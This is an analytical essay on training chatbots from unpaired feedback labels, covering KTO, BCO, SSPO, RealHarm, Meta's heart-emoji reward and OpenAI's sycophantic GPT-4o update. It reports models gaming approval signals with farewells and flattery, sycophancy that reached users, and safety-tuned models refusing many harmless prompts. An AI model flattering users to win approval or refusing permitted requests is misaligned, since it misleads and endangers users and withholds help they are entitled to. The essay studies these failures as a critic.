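Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a way to filter out mislabelled examples. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-down on a sound answer, hundreds of good labels on similar answers can still raise its probability. Once its reward is 50 above $z_0$, the accidental label has less than 3% of the maximum effect. DPO instead gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, whether or not their labels are correct. This may explain why KTO did so much worse with a curve like DPO's. However, the researchers did not check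 which labels in UltraFeedback were wrong, so ignoring difficult examples may have helped for some other reason.

A correct report of a rare and severe harm can lose its effect in the same way. If most users like confident answers about medicines, their good labels will also make the dangerous advice about heart tablets more likely. KTO can't distinguish the woman's complaint from an accidental click, because both are bad labels on answers that other labels favour. The severity of the harm makes no difference because the loss has no term for it.

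A report isn't ignored just because it is rare. Every label has its full effect at the start of training, when all rewards are zero. It keeps most of that effect unless other examples push the output's reward far from $z_0$. Reports about a kind of answer that people usually like are most at risk of being ignored.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can ignore examples the model needs to learn from, and suggest using a lower $\beta$ and training for longer. With $\beta = 0.01$, a label 50 away from $z_0$ keeps 94% of the maximum effect, but that maximum is ten times smaller, so training takes longer. A company could also check severe reports and give the genuine ones a larger weight. With the usual $\beta$, a report 50 away from $z_0$ would need a weight of about 38 to regain the maximum effect.

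### When raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, if DPO trains until it can't reduce its loss any further, the model's final preference is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model produced B ten times as often as A, the trained model will produce A about six times as often as B. But if the reference model produced B 100 times as often, the trained model will still produce B 1.7 times as often as A, even though most raters prefer A. DPO leaves B, the minority's choice, more likely than A whenever the reference model produced B more than about 58 times as often as A.

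KTO with equal weights would always produce A in both cases, and would still do so if only 51% of raters preferred A. DPO would then multiply the reference model's odds of A by just 1.5. These results are for a fully trained model with only two possible answers, so real models will be less extreme. But they show that KTO's ideal solution depends on which answer the majority prefers, not on how large the majority is.

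Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage, and for many disagreements it is. If most readers prefer a shorter answer, a chatbot shouldn't keep giving the long one just because it did so before training. But following the majority is a poor rule for harms that fall on a minority. Suppose 100 people ask whether they can skip a dose of their medicine, and the chatbot tells them all yes. The advice is fine for 90 of them, who click thumbs-up. The other ten are on a heart medicine, fall ill after skipping a dose, and click thumbs-down. KTO with equal weights will make the chatbot more likely to give this advice.

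To reverse this, the company would have to give bad labels more than nine times the weight of good ones. KTO would then discourage every answer that more than 10% of raters disliked, including answers disliked only for their tone. A better solution is to put the missing information in the prompt. If users name their medicine, most labels on prompts that name a heart medicine will be bad, and the model can learn to answer those prompts differently. This doesn't help when the chatbot can't identify who is at risk, or when disabled users find an answer demeaning and most other users don't.

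Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that majority rule conflicts with theories of fairness such as the philosopher John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off. They suggest that companies could collect more feedback from under-represented groups and offer different models to different users. For severe harms, a limit on acceptable harm, such as the cost limit in *Safe RLHF*, seems more suitable than a vote.

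### Tests on safety data

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested KTO on Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They wanted to stop an 8-billion-parameter model called SEA-Lion from continuing toxic conversations without making it refuse harmless ones. They turned posts from Singaporean forums into prompts, half of them unsafe. Each unsafe prompt had a pair of answers, with GPT-4o's refusal labelled good and SEA-Lion's original answer labelled bad. Each safe prompt had only SEA-Lion's original answer, labelled good.

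Unlike DPO, which could use only the pairs, KTO could use all the data. Before applying either method, the researchers trained the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

| | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on the pairs | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
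| Fine-tuning, then KTO on the pairs | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on all the data | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

Trained on the same pairs, KTO refused even more safe prompts than DPO did. When its training data also included the good answers to safe prompts, these false refusals fell from 30.6% to 1.0%. KTO's advantage in this study therefore came from its ability to use unpaired good examples. A company that trained only on reported answers and suitable refusals would probably get a model that refuses too much, so it also needs examples of harmless requests that the chatbot answered well.

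The study's evidence on toxicity is weaker. In the results, toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83% rather than the 99% claimed in the abstract, and fine-tuning alone achieved most of it. Because the final model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, nearly all of the remaining "toxic" answers must have been refusals that the automatic toxicity classifier flagged, unless the program that detected refusals was wrong. The small differences in toxicity between the trained models may therefore reflect how they worded their refusals. The training labels were also crude. Every original answer to an unsafe prompt counted as bad, although the classifier flagged only about half of such answers in the test set as toxic.

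Lim and colleagues also found a problem with $z_0$. When they used KTO without fine-tuning first, the model's estimated distance from the reference model jumped during training, and they suspect that this weakened learning from the bad examples. They point out that KTO pushes harder on a good answer with a reward of 10 when the batch's $z_0$ is 10 than when it is 5, even though a higher $z_0$ means the model has already moved further from its starting point.

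KTO-S, a modified version of KTO, adds $z_0$ to the size of the reward instead of subtracting it from the reward. Labels then have less effect the further the model has moved from the reference model. The border between gains and losses is always zero, so $z_0$ no longer acts as a baseline. Training was steadier, but the model fine-tuned with KTO-S refused 4.1% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% for the one fine-tuned with KTO.

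Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) also found excessive refusals in medical chatbots, in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*. They had four models answer synthetic medical prompts, some harmful, and used a judge model to label each answer good or bad. They trained on these labels with KTO and then on pairs with DPO. KTO could use every answer, but DPO required them to generate a second answer to each prompt and discard those that didn't show the intended behaviour.

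In the first round, each model judged its own answers. Meditron, a model with extra medical training, improved its safety score from 0.57 to 0.81 after the DPO stage. But the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered with undue caution rose from 17% to 79%. This happened even though the training data included harmless prompts, so such examples don't help much if the judge labels them badly.

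*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared KTO with DPO and two other methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using a mixture of general and safety data. KTO and DPO gave the most accurate answers. DPO and PPO, a method that trains the chatbot against a separate reward model, did best on safety, which included avoiding needless refusals. A larger Llama model did the scoring, and its safety judgements agreed with human ones 98.4% of the time. DPO did better than KTO on safety even though KTO's safety labels reflected actual safety judgements and not just which answer was better. Those labels came from splitting pairs in which one answer was labelled safe and the other unsafe.

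## When good and bad labels come from different prompts

KTO pools all good and bad labels, regardless of which prompts they came from. In a deployed assistant, praise and complaints probably come from different kinds of prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a public library of training methods, describes a chatbot that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up clicks come mostly from people who wanted help with writing, and its thumbs-down clicks come mostly from programmers. The topic of a prompt then predicts the label. Training can reduce its loss by making the chatbot's usual answers about code less likely, whether or not they are sound, without learning what was wrong with the bad ones.

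Users' habits can produce the same mismatch even when quality doesn't vary. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying an answer, which satisfied users often do after a factual question but rarely do in open conversation. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot, used two samples of about 100,000 conversations, one random and one limited to conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers mostly analyzed the random sample because they suspected that some users and tasks were much more likely than others to draw a click.

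Paired preferences avoid the problem because both outputs answer the same prompt, so neither the topic nor the rater's threshold affects the comparison. With unpaired labels, a developer has to correct for the difference in prompts or supply the missing comparison.

### A classifier in place of comparisons

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed a method, BCO, that trains the chatbot as a classifier of its own labelled outputs. Let $s(x,y) = \beta\, r(x,y)$ be an output's score, where $r$ is the implied reward that KTO also uses and $\beta$ is the same kind of constant. The classifier's probability that the label is good is $\sigma(s)$. For a good output with score $s_g$ and a bad output with score $s_b$, its loss is

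$$-\log \sigma(s_g) - \log \sigma(-s_b).$$

If the two outputs answered the same prompt, DPO's loss would be $-\log \sigma(s_g - s_b)$. A few lines show that the classifier's loss is always larger. Write $a = s_g$ and $b = -s_b$. Since $-\log \sigma(a) = \log(1 + e^{-a})$,

$$-\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(b) = \log\left[(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b})\right] = \log\left[1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}\right].$$

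DPO's loss is $\log[1 + e^{-(a+b)}]$, which is the same expression without the last two terms. Both terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, and if the classifier's loss is close to zero, DPO's must be too.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the good output has a score of 3 and the bad one a score of 1. DPO's loss is 0.13 because the good output scores higher, but the classifier's loss is 1.36. Nearly all of that comes from the bad output, which the classifier labels as good because its score is above zero.

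Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a number $\delta$ (delta) from every score. This leaves DPO's loss unchanged, since $(s_g - \delta) - (s_b - \delta) = s_g - s_b$. The two extra terms become $e^{-(s_g - \delta)}$ and $e^{s_b - \delta}$. Their product doesn't depend on $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens at $\delta = (s_g + s_b)/2$. In the example, $\delta$ is 2 and the classifier's loss falls to 0.63. For a whole dataset, Jung and colleagues use the midpoint of the two average scores,

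$$\delta = \frac{\text{mean score of good examples} + \text{mean score of bad examples}}{2}.$$

This $\delta$ is BCO's baseline. Unlike KTO's $z_0$, it depends on the labels and can be negative. Jung and colleagues argue that it needs to be, because the average implied reward on the reference model's outputs falls further below zero as the trained model moves away from the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO on the Capybara dataset, $z_0$ dropped to zero early and stayed there, so KTO had no moving baseline. Lim and colleagues saw $z_0$ jump in their Singlish experiment, so its behaviour evidently varies with the data.

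The midpoint also matters when complaints outnumber praise. If good examples average a score of 2 and bad ones −2, the midpoint is 0 however many there are of each, but the average of a batch with one good example and nine bad ones is −1.6. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes BCO's $\delta$ as a joint average of this kind and criticises it for drifting towards the more common label. Its remedy is to keep separate running averages for the two groups and take their midpoint, which matches the formula Jung and colleagues give.

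BCO gives outlying labels more weight than KTO does. With $\beta = 0.1$, a thumbs-down on an answer whose implied reward is 50 above the baseline has less than 3% of its maximum effect under KTO and 99% under BCO. Under BCO, correct complaints about popular but dangerous answers therefore have nearly their full effect, but so do accidental clicks.

### Reweighting the complaints

The proof compares a good and a bad output for one prompt. It extends to separate collections of good and bad examples only if both contain the same mix of prompts. The 2024 version of BCO tries to create that mix by giving each bad example a weight. To match the prompts that drew praise, a bad example with prompt $x$ needs the weight

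$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{p(x \mid \text{bad})} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{bad})}{p(\text{good})}.$$

Jung and colleagues use only the first factor on the right, which is correct when good and bad labels are equally common overall. If bad labels outnumbered good ones nine to one on every topic, there would be no mismatch to correct, but the first factor alone would still reduce the weight of every complaint to a ninth.

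A separate classifier estimates $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ from the prompt without seeing the answer. In an invented example with 1,000 labels of each kind, the weights come out as follows:

| Topic | Good labels | Bad labels | Weight of each bad label | Total weight of bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Coding | 190 | 500 | 0.38 | 190 |
| Medicines | 10 | 300 | 0.033 | 10 |

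After weighting, the answers labeled bad have the same mix of topics as those labeled good. The topic no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to rely on differences between the answers.

Jung and colleagues tested the shift and the weighting separately and together. The paper's running text gives other figures for this test, but its table reports these win rates:

| | Without weighting | With weighting |
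|---|---|---|
| Without the shift | 12.18% | 14.84% |
| With the shift | 13.75% | 16.16% |

Both changes helped, and using them together gained 4.0 percentage points, close to the sum of the separate gains. The weighting contributed more than the shift. KTO did worse than the starting model in one of the settings that used flan-v2-niv2, a collection of language tasks. It also did worse than the starting model when used to train StableLM, a small language model, on both datasets based on Llama-2.

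Jung and colleagues simulated the user feedback in these tests from the scores in UltraFeedback, counting an answer as good if it scored 5. GPT-4 gave those scores, so in effect one rater applied one standard throughout. The experiment is reasonable evidence that reweighting helps when topics differ, but it leaves out how much real users vary in what they would click as good.

Jung and colleagues dropped the weighting from the version they published in July 2025, although the TRL library still offers it. The later experiments use HelpSteer2, a dataset with two rated answers per prompt, where most prompts were written by real users. An answer with the top helpfulness score of 4 counted as good and anything lower as bad. The researchers excluded ties, so each prompt had at most one good answer. The published share of good labels (38.65%) therefore implies that about 77% of prompts had one good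 and one bad answer, and the other 23% had two bad ones. Because good and bad labels came from much the same prompts, the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when they come from different ones.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
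| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

In both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares answers to general requests. BCO beat KTO in all four columns. KTO again fell below the starting model in one of them, Qwen's AlpacaEval score, but so did DPO and BCO. The comparison may also be unfair to KTO, because Jung and colleagues report giving its bad labels a weight of 1.58 although bad labels were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint and the weight went to the good labels, the bad labels had about 2.5 times as much total weight as the good ones. The KTO paper recommends giving the good labels at least as much total weight as the bad ones.

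### Topics that draw only complaints

With this weighting, the chatbot can learn least from complaints about the area where it does most harm. In the invented example, the 300 complaints about medicines together count for as much as ten unweighted complaints. If nobody had praised an answer about medicines, those complaints would have a weight of zero and would not affect training.

The formula is working as intended, because it matches complaints to the prompts that drew praise, and hardly any of those were about medicines. The method requires overlap, meaning that each kind of prompt has some good labels and some bad ones. Without overlap, the data contain no comparison between good and bad responses to the same kind of prompt. A collection of harm reports has no good labels, so BCO can't use it until a developer adds some from elsewhere. Those labels need to come from similar prompts,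 since thumbs-up clicks on recipes and cover letters don't help much with complaints about heart tablets.

Weighting loses information even when the two sets of prompts partly overlap. The writing complaints in the example have weights of 4 and dominate the total, so the 1,000 weighted complaints provide about as much information as 306 equally weighted ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard compromise of raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This makes estimates less erratic but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. With a power of one half, complaints about medicines would make up 7% of the total weight of complaints, compared with 1% under full weighting and 30% under none.

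Hugging Face's implementation uses a cruder safeguard, which by default keeps every weight between 0.5 and 10. Complaints about medicines would then have a weight of 0.5 each and make up 12.5% of the total, so the topics would no longer match. For a company that cares about rare and serious harm, this limit may matter more than anything in the derivation.

Jung and colleagues also considered a reversed weighting and one based on entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. The reversed weighting multiplies the weight of each good example by $p(\text{bad} \mid x)/p(\text{good} \mid x)$, so that the good examples match the complaints in topic. All 300 complaints about medicines would keep their full weight, and each of the ten good answers about medicines would count 30 times. This suits harm reports better, but a single mistaken thumbs-up could do a lot of damage. If one of the ten came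 from a patient delighted to hear that she could stop her tablets, training would give that answer the weight of 30 good labels. If the topic had no good labels, the method would have no good examples to reweight.

Entropy weighting can give the most weight to prompts where good and bad labels are about equally likely. The weight is the entropy of the label, which ranges from 0 for a prompt that gets only complaints to 1 bit when both labels are equally likely. In the example, writing would have a weight of 0.72, coding 0.85 and medicines 0.21. No label can dominate, because the weight never exceeds 1. But if good and bad examples on a topic have the same weight, complaints about medicines still outnumber praise by 30 to 1, and a topic with only complaints still has no influence.

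All of these weightings also assume that outputs are comparable given the prompt, meaning that the good and bad answers to a kind of prompt resemble the winners and losers raters would pick if they saw both. This assumption can fail even when the prompts match perfectly, because people may have different thresholds for calling an answer good or bad. For instance, worried patients may mark down a careful answer while relaxed ones praise a sloppy one. A similar error can occur when the classifier treats different prompts as alike. "Yes, you can skip a dose" may be a good answer about vitamins and a dangerous one about a heart medicine, although both prompts are about skipping tablets.

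Training can go badly when very few answers are labeled good. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH, a public preference dataset, after discarding 99% of the good answers. With the values of $\beta$ that had worked best before, KTO's win rate was 22.56%, and that of PRO-B, the method the paper proposes, was 5.57%. Both models produced many repeated and meaningless words. Making $\beta$ ten or a hundred times larger didn't solve the problem. Adjusting a second setting in PRO-B, which balances learning from the labels against staying close to the reference model, raised its win rate. A developer who has almost nothing but complaints can therefore limit the loss in quality by careful tuning.

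### Setting a threshold with a few pairs

One way to supply the missing comparison is to collect a small number of pairs and use them to interpret a large number of unpaired answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, call their version of this SSPO. It works as follows:

1. The model trains on the pairs. An answer's reward is the average log-probability that the model gives to its words, multiplied by a constant.
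2. The program estimates how rewards are distributed among winning answers and among losing answers, then finds the threshold that misclassifies the fewest.
3. It labels each unpaired answer good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if it is below. Training then treats the answer as having won or lost against an imaginary answer exactly at the threshold, much as *Safe RLHF* used an imaginary answer on the border of safety.
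4. At the start, the pairs have all the weight. Their weight then shrinks, at the lowest to their share of the data, while the program keeps updating the threshold.

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used 611 pairs (1% of UltraFeedback) and 20,786 unpaired answers from another collection, UltraChat. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval. The best rival trained on the same 611 pairs reached 18.2%, and the best rival trained on 6,113 pairs reached 19.1%. For this model, adding the unpaired answers evidently helped more than using ten times as many pairs.

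SSPO did not lead in every test. With 611 pairs, a Llama 3 model trained with SSPO scored 14.8% and one trained with another method scored 14.9%. With 6,113 pairs, SSPO led again, by 20.7% to 16.7%. In a test with 1,093 pairs of answers to medical questions, DPO produced the highest score for a Mistral-based model, 8.7%.

A smaller test makes it less clear where the gains come from. Lee and colleagues built artificial pairs in which the shorter of two words was always the better answer, then swapped the winner and loser in half of the pairs. SSPO reached 75.7% accuracy with ten such pairs and 56.3% with 100. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better, so the accuracy can't have come from the preferences in the pairs, although Lee and colleagues present it as robustness to noise. The model may already have been biased towards short words, or the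 researchers' choice of settings may have favoured them.

SSPO's theory also relies on a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a single threshold separates every winning answer from every losing one if the two groups' average rewards are far enough apart. For 611 pairs, a 95% guarantee and equal spread in both groups, the averages must be about nine standard deviations apart. But their plots show the two groups overlapping heavily early in training. The method can still work when some labels are wrong, but the proof doesn't explain why.

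SSPO's biggest limitation for harm reports is that it creates its own labels for the unpaired answers instead of using existing good or bad labels. It bases them on the reward, which measures how readily the model would produce an answer. Fluent, confident advice to stop taking heart tablets could easily score above the threshold, and training would then make that advice more likely. A developer with harm reports could replace SSPO's labels with those from the reports and use the pairs only to set the threshold, but Lee and colleagues did not test that.

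The threshold is also the same for every prompt, so answers to easy requests are still compared with answers to hard ones. It lies between typical winners and typical losers, which may be far from the border between safe and harmful answers. If both answers in most of the medical pairs were dangerous, about half of the dangerous answers would be above it. The developer also has to assume, before training, what share of the unpaired answers is good. Lee and colleagues found that assuming 50% worked best, and that assuming 10% or 90% lowered the Mistral model's win rate from 30.0% to about 26%. They didn't test unpaired data that really were 90% bad, as a file of complaints might be.

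Even so, a few hundred pairs are affordable. Lee and colleagues cite estimates of $10 to $30 for an expert comparison, so 611 pairs would cost about $6,000 to $18,000. A company would do best to buy pairs on the topics that draw complaints, because pairs about cover letters do little to help set the threshold for medical advice.

### Rewriting the harmful answer

A developer can also keep the harmful answer from a report and write a safe answer to the same prompt. This creates a pair even when the good and bad prompts don't overlap. If the company in the invented example wrote a safe answer to match each of the 300 bad answers about medicines, it would have 310 good answers on that topic instead of ten.

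For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 public incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news. They kept those with credible evidence of a text conversation and with all or much of its wording available, which left 68 conversations. GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each, changing only the chatbot's messages. The researchers then checked and edited the drafts by hand, so that each harmful conversation had a safe counterpart.

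Le Jeune and colleagues used the collection to test moderation systems, programs that flag unsafe messages. The safe versions show whether a system detects the fault or merely reacts to the topic. The counts for seven of the systems were:

| System | Harmful conversations flagged, of 68 | Safe versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
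| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

Lakera flagged almost as many safe conversations as harmful ones, so its flags say little about whether the chatbot misbehaved. Without the safe versions, it would have looked better than Azure's system. (The false-positive rates printed in the paper divide by the number of flagged conversations, not by the 68 safe ones. For LLM Guard the paper gives 40%, but 35 of 68 is 51%.)

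The comparison is somewhat uneven. For systems that can't read a whole conversation, Le Jeune and colleagues checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the harmful versions, but only the chatbot's in the safe ones. A system that flagged an alarming question could therefore get credit for detecting a harmful conversation without any penalty on the safe version. The general-purpose models also had advantages, since their instructions listed the hazard categories that the researchers had derived from these incidents, and GPT-4o had drafted the safe answers that it then judged.

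Rewriting a harmful answer can also leave later turns that no longer make sense. A user asked Meta's BlenderBot who is a terrorist, and it named Maria Renske Schaake, a Dutch politician. The user then asked who she was. In the safe rewrite, the chatbot defines terrorism without naming anyone, but the user still asks about Schaake, whom nobody has mentioned. A developer who wanted to train on this pair could end the conversation at the first corrected answer.

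Differences in style are harder to remove. BlenderBot accused Schaake in a single sentence, while the safe answer is longer and advises using reputable sources. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to write like GPT-4o instead of learning not to make false accusations. Style would then replace topic as the shortcut. Asking the rewriter to change as little as possible would reduce this risk.

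Nobody has yet reported training a chatbot on the 68 RealHarm pairs, which are only about a ninth as many as the smallest set of UltraFeedback pairs that Lee and colleagues used. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a quantitative benchmark. They define harm as damage to the organisation that runs the chatbot, and damage to reputation accounts for almost 90% of the incidents. A patient's private complaint about her tablets is unlikely to appear in such a collection.

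A company has the transcripts behind its own reports and could rewrite far more of the harmful answers in them. Rewriting is difficult when it requires knowing the right answer. Almost anyone can remove an insult, but a pharmacist or doctor needs to write or check a safe answer about stopping a heart medicine. If the rewriter gets the dose wrong, training on the pair will teach the chatbot to prefer one harmful answer to another.

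## User reactions as a training signal in deployed assistants

Some companies train their assistants on live users' reactions, though most users never react. The fullest published account is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart emojis. Users add these to an answer by pressing and holding it.

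### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. When the share of a new user's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures don't show that answers that earn hearts bring users back, because people who like a chatbot may both click more and return more. Users may also return because they have come to depend on the chatbot.

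Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled one million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. They labeled answers with a heart 1 and the others 0, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the label from the answer and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Because hearts are over-represented in the training data, the model's probabilities need the intercept correction before they can be used as estimates of how often users give hearts.

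Given one answer with a heart and one without, the predictor would score the first higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also had ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts, and used the predictor to score the answers. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta could therefore predict, before releasing a new version, whether it would get fewer hearts.

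The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons. The versions differed in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
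|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, compared with no heart reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise means 280 more hearts per million answers. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats all prompts as independent, although one user may send dozens. Accounting for repeat users would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

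Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the larger gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the answer from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but less dramatic than 16% sounds.

### Farewells, cheerfulness and refusals

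The two versions trained with the heart reward were more cheerful than the one trained without it, and they kept trying to end the conversation. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on that reward said "Bye!" and wished the user well turn after turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one without the reward.

The farewells come from using one baseline for every point in a conversation. Users tend to add a heart as they leave, perhaps as thanks for the whole conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A developer would have to compare a farewell with other possible answers at the same point to find out whether it is a good answer. The predictor's input included the earlier turns, so it could have learned to adjust for the point in the conversation. It evidently did so only in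 part, since one high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting.

The cheerfulness probably comes from treating silence as a bad label. A correct answer about tax that satisfied the user but got no heart is labelled the same as an insult. Positive-unlabelled learning basically assumes that satisfied users are equally likely to click for any kind of answer, in which case these labels would not distort the ranking. In fact, hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and mostly went to answers with a warm tone. The live gains were also largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found the predictor poor at telling true answers from false ones and considered it useful only for tone and style.

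The predictor also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. It was a mistake to assume that an answer without approval is a worse answer. A better baseline might not have helped, because many users would have preferred a harmful answer even if they had seen it beside a correct refusal of the same request. The researchers tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

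In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested how well a reward model learns without pairs. They took a public dataset of paired preferences, kept one answer at random from each pair, and trained on the single labels. This model ranked pairs about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. But the labels came from comparisons, as in the original KTO experiments, so the farewells in the live test are better evidence of how real clicks can mislead.

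### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that users complained about in April 2025. According to the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on 24 April and the withdrawal began on 28 April, so the episode was shorter than Dai and colleagues suggest.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several weighted reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much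 focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so OpenAI may have already been using these clicks and only increased their role in the update.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can outweigh the main one. Suppose the main signal scores careful advice about heart tablets 1 point above agreeable advice, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable advice 2 points higher. With weights of 1 for the main signal and 0.4 for the thumbs signal, the careful advice leads by 0.2. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.6, the agreeable advice leads by 0.2, and training will favour it on every prompt like this one. OpenAI's accounts give neither the real weights nor the result of training without the thumbs signal, so they don't establish how much of the change that signal caused.

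OpenAI had four kinds of check before launch, and none of them stopped the update:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
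- In a live test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI launched because of the live test, despite its testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The test used thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win users' approval should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is sound. Meta's correlation of 0.95 has the same limitation, since it shows that hearts can be predicted but not whether the answers did any harm.

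Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce small updates and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

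Paired preferences might not have prevented the problem, because comparing two answers removes differences in how strictly users rate but still records a preference for flattery. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

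### When the user likes the harmful answer

If the woman with the heart condition gave the advice a thumbs-up and fell ill two weeks later, her click would still count as a good label. Harm to someone other than the user may never produce a bad label. If a man asks for a message that will frighten his former partner and likes the result, he gives it a thumbs-up, and she has no way to rate it.

A thumbs-down helps a developer find harm only if users are more likely to give it to harmful conversations than to harmless ones. Suppose 1% of rated conversations do harm that users don't notice, and users give these conversations a thumbs-up 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. Then 1.1% of the conversations with a thumbs-up are harmful, compared with 0.7% of those with a thumbs-down. Staff looking for this kind of harm would find more of it by reading rated conversations at random than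 by reading the same number with a thumbs-down.

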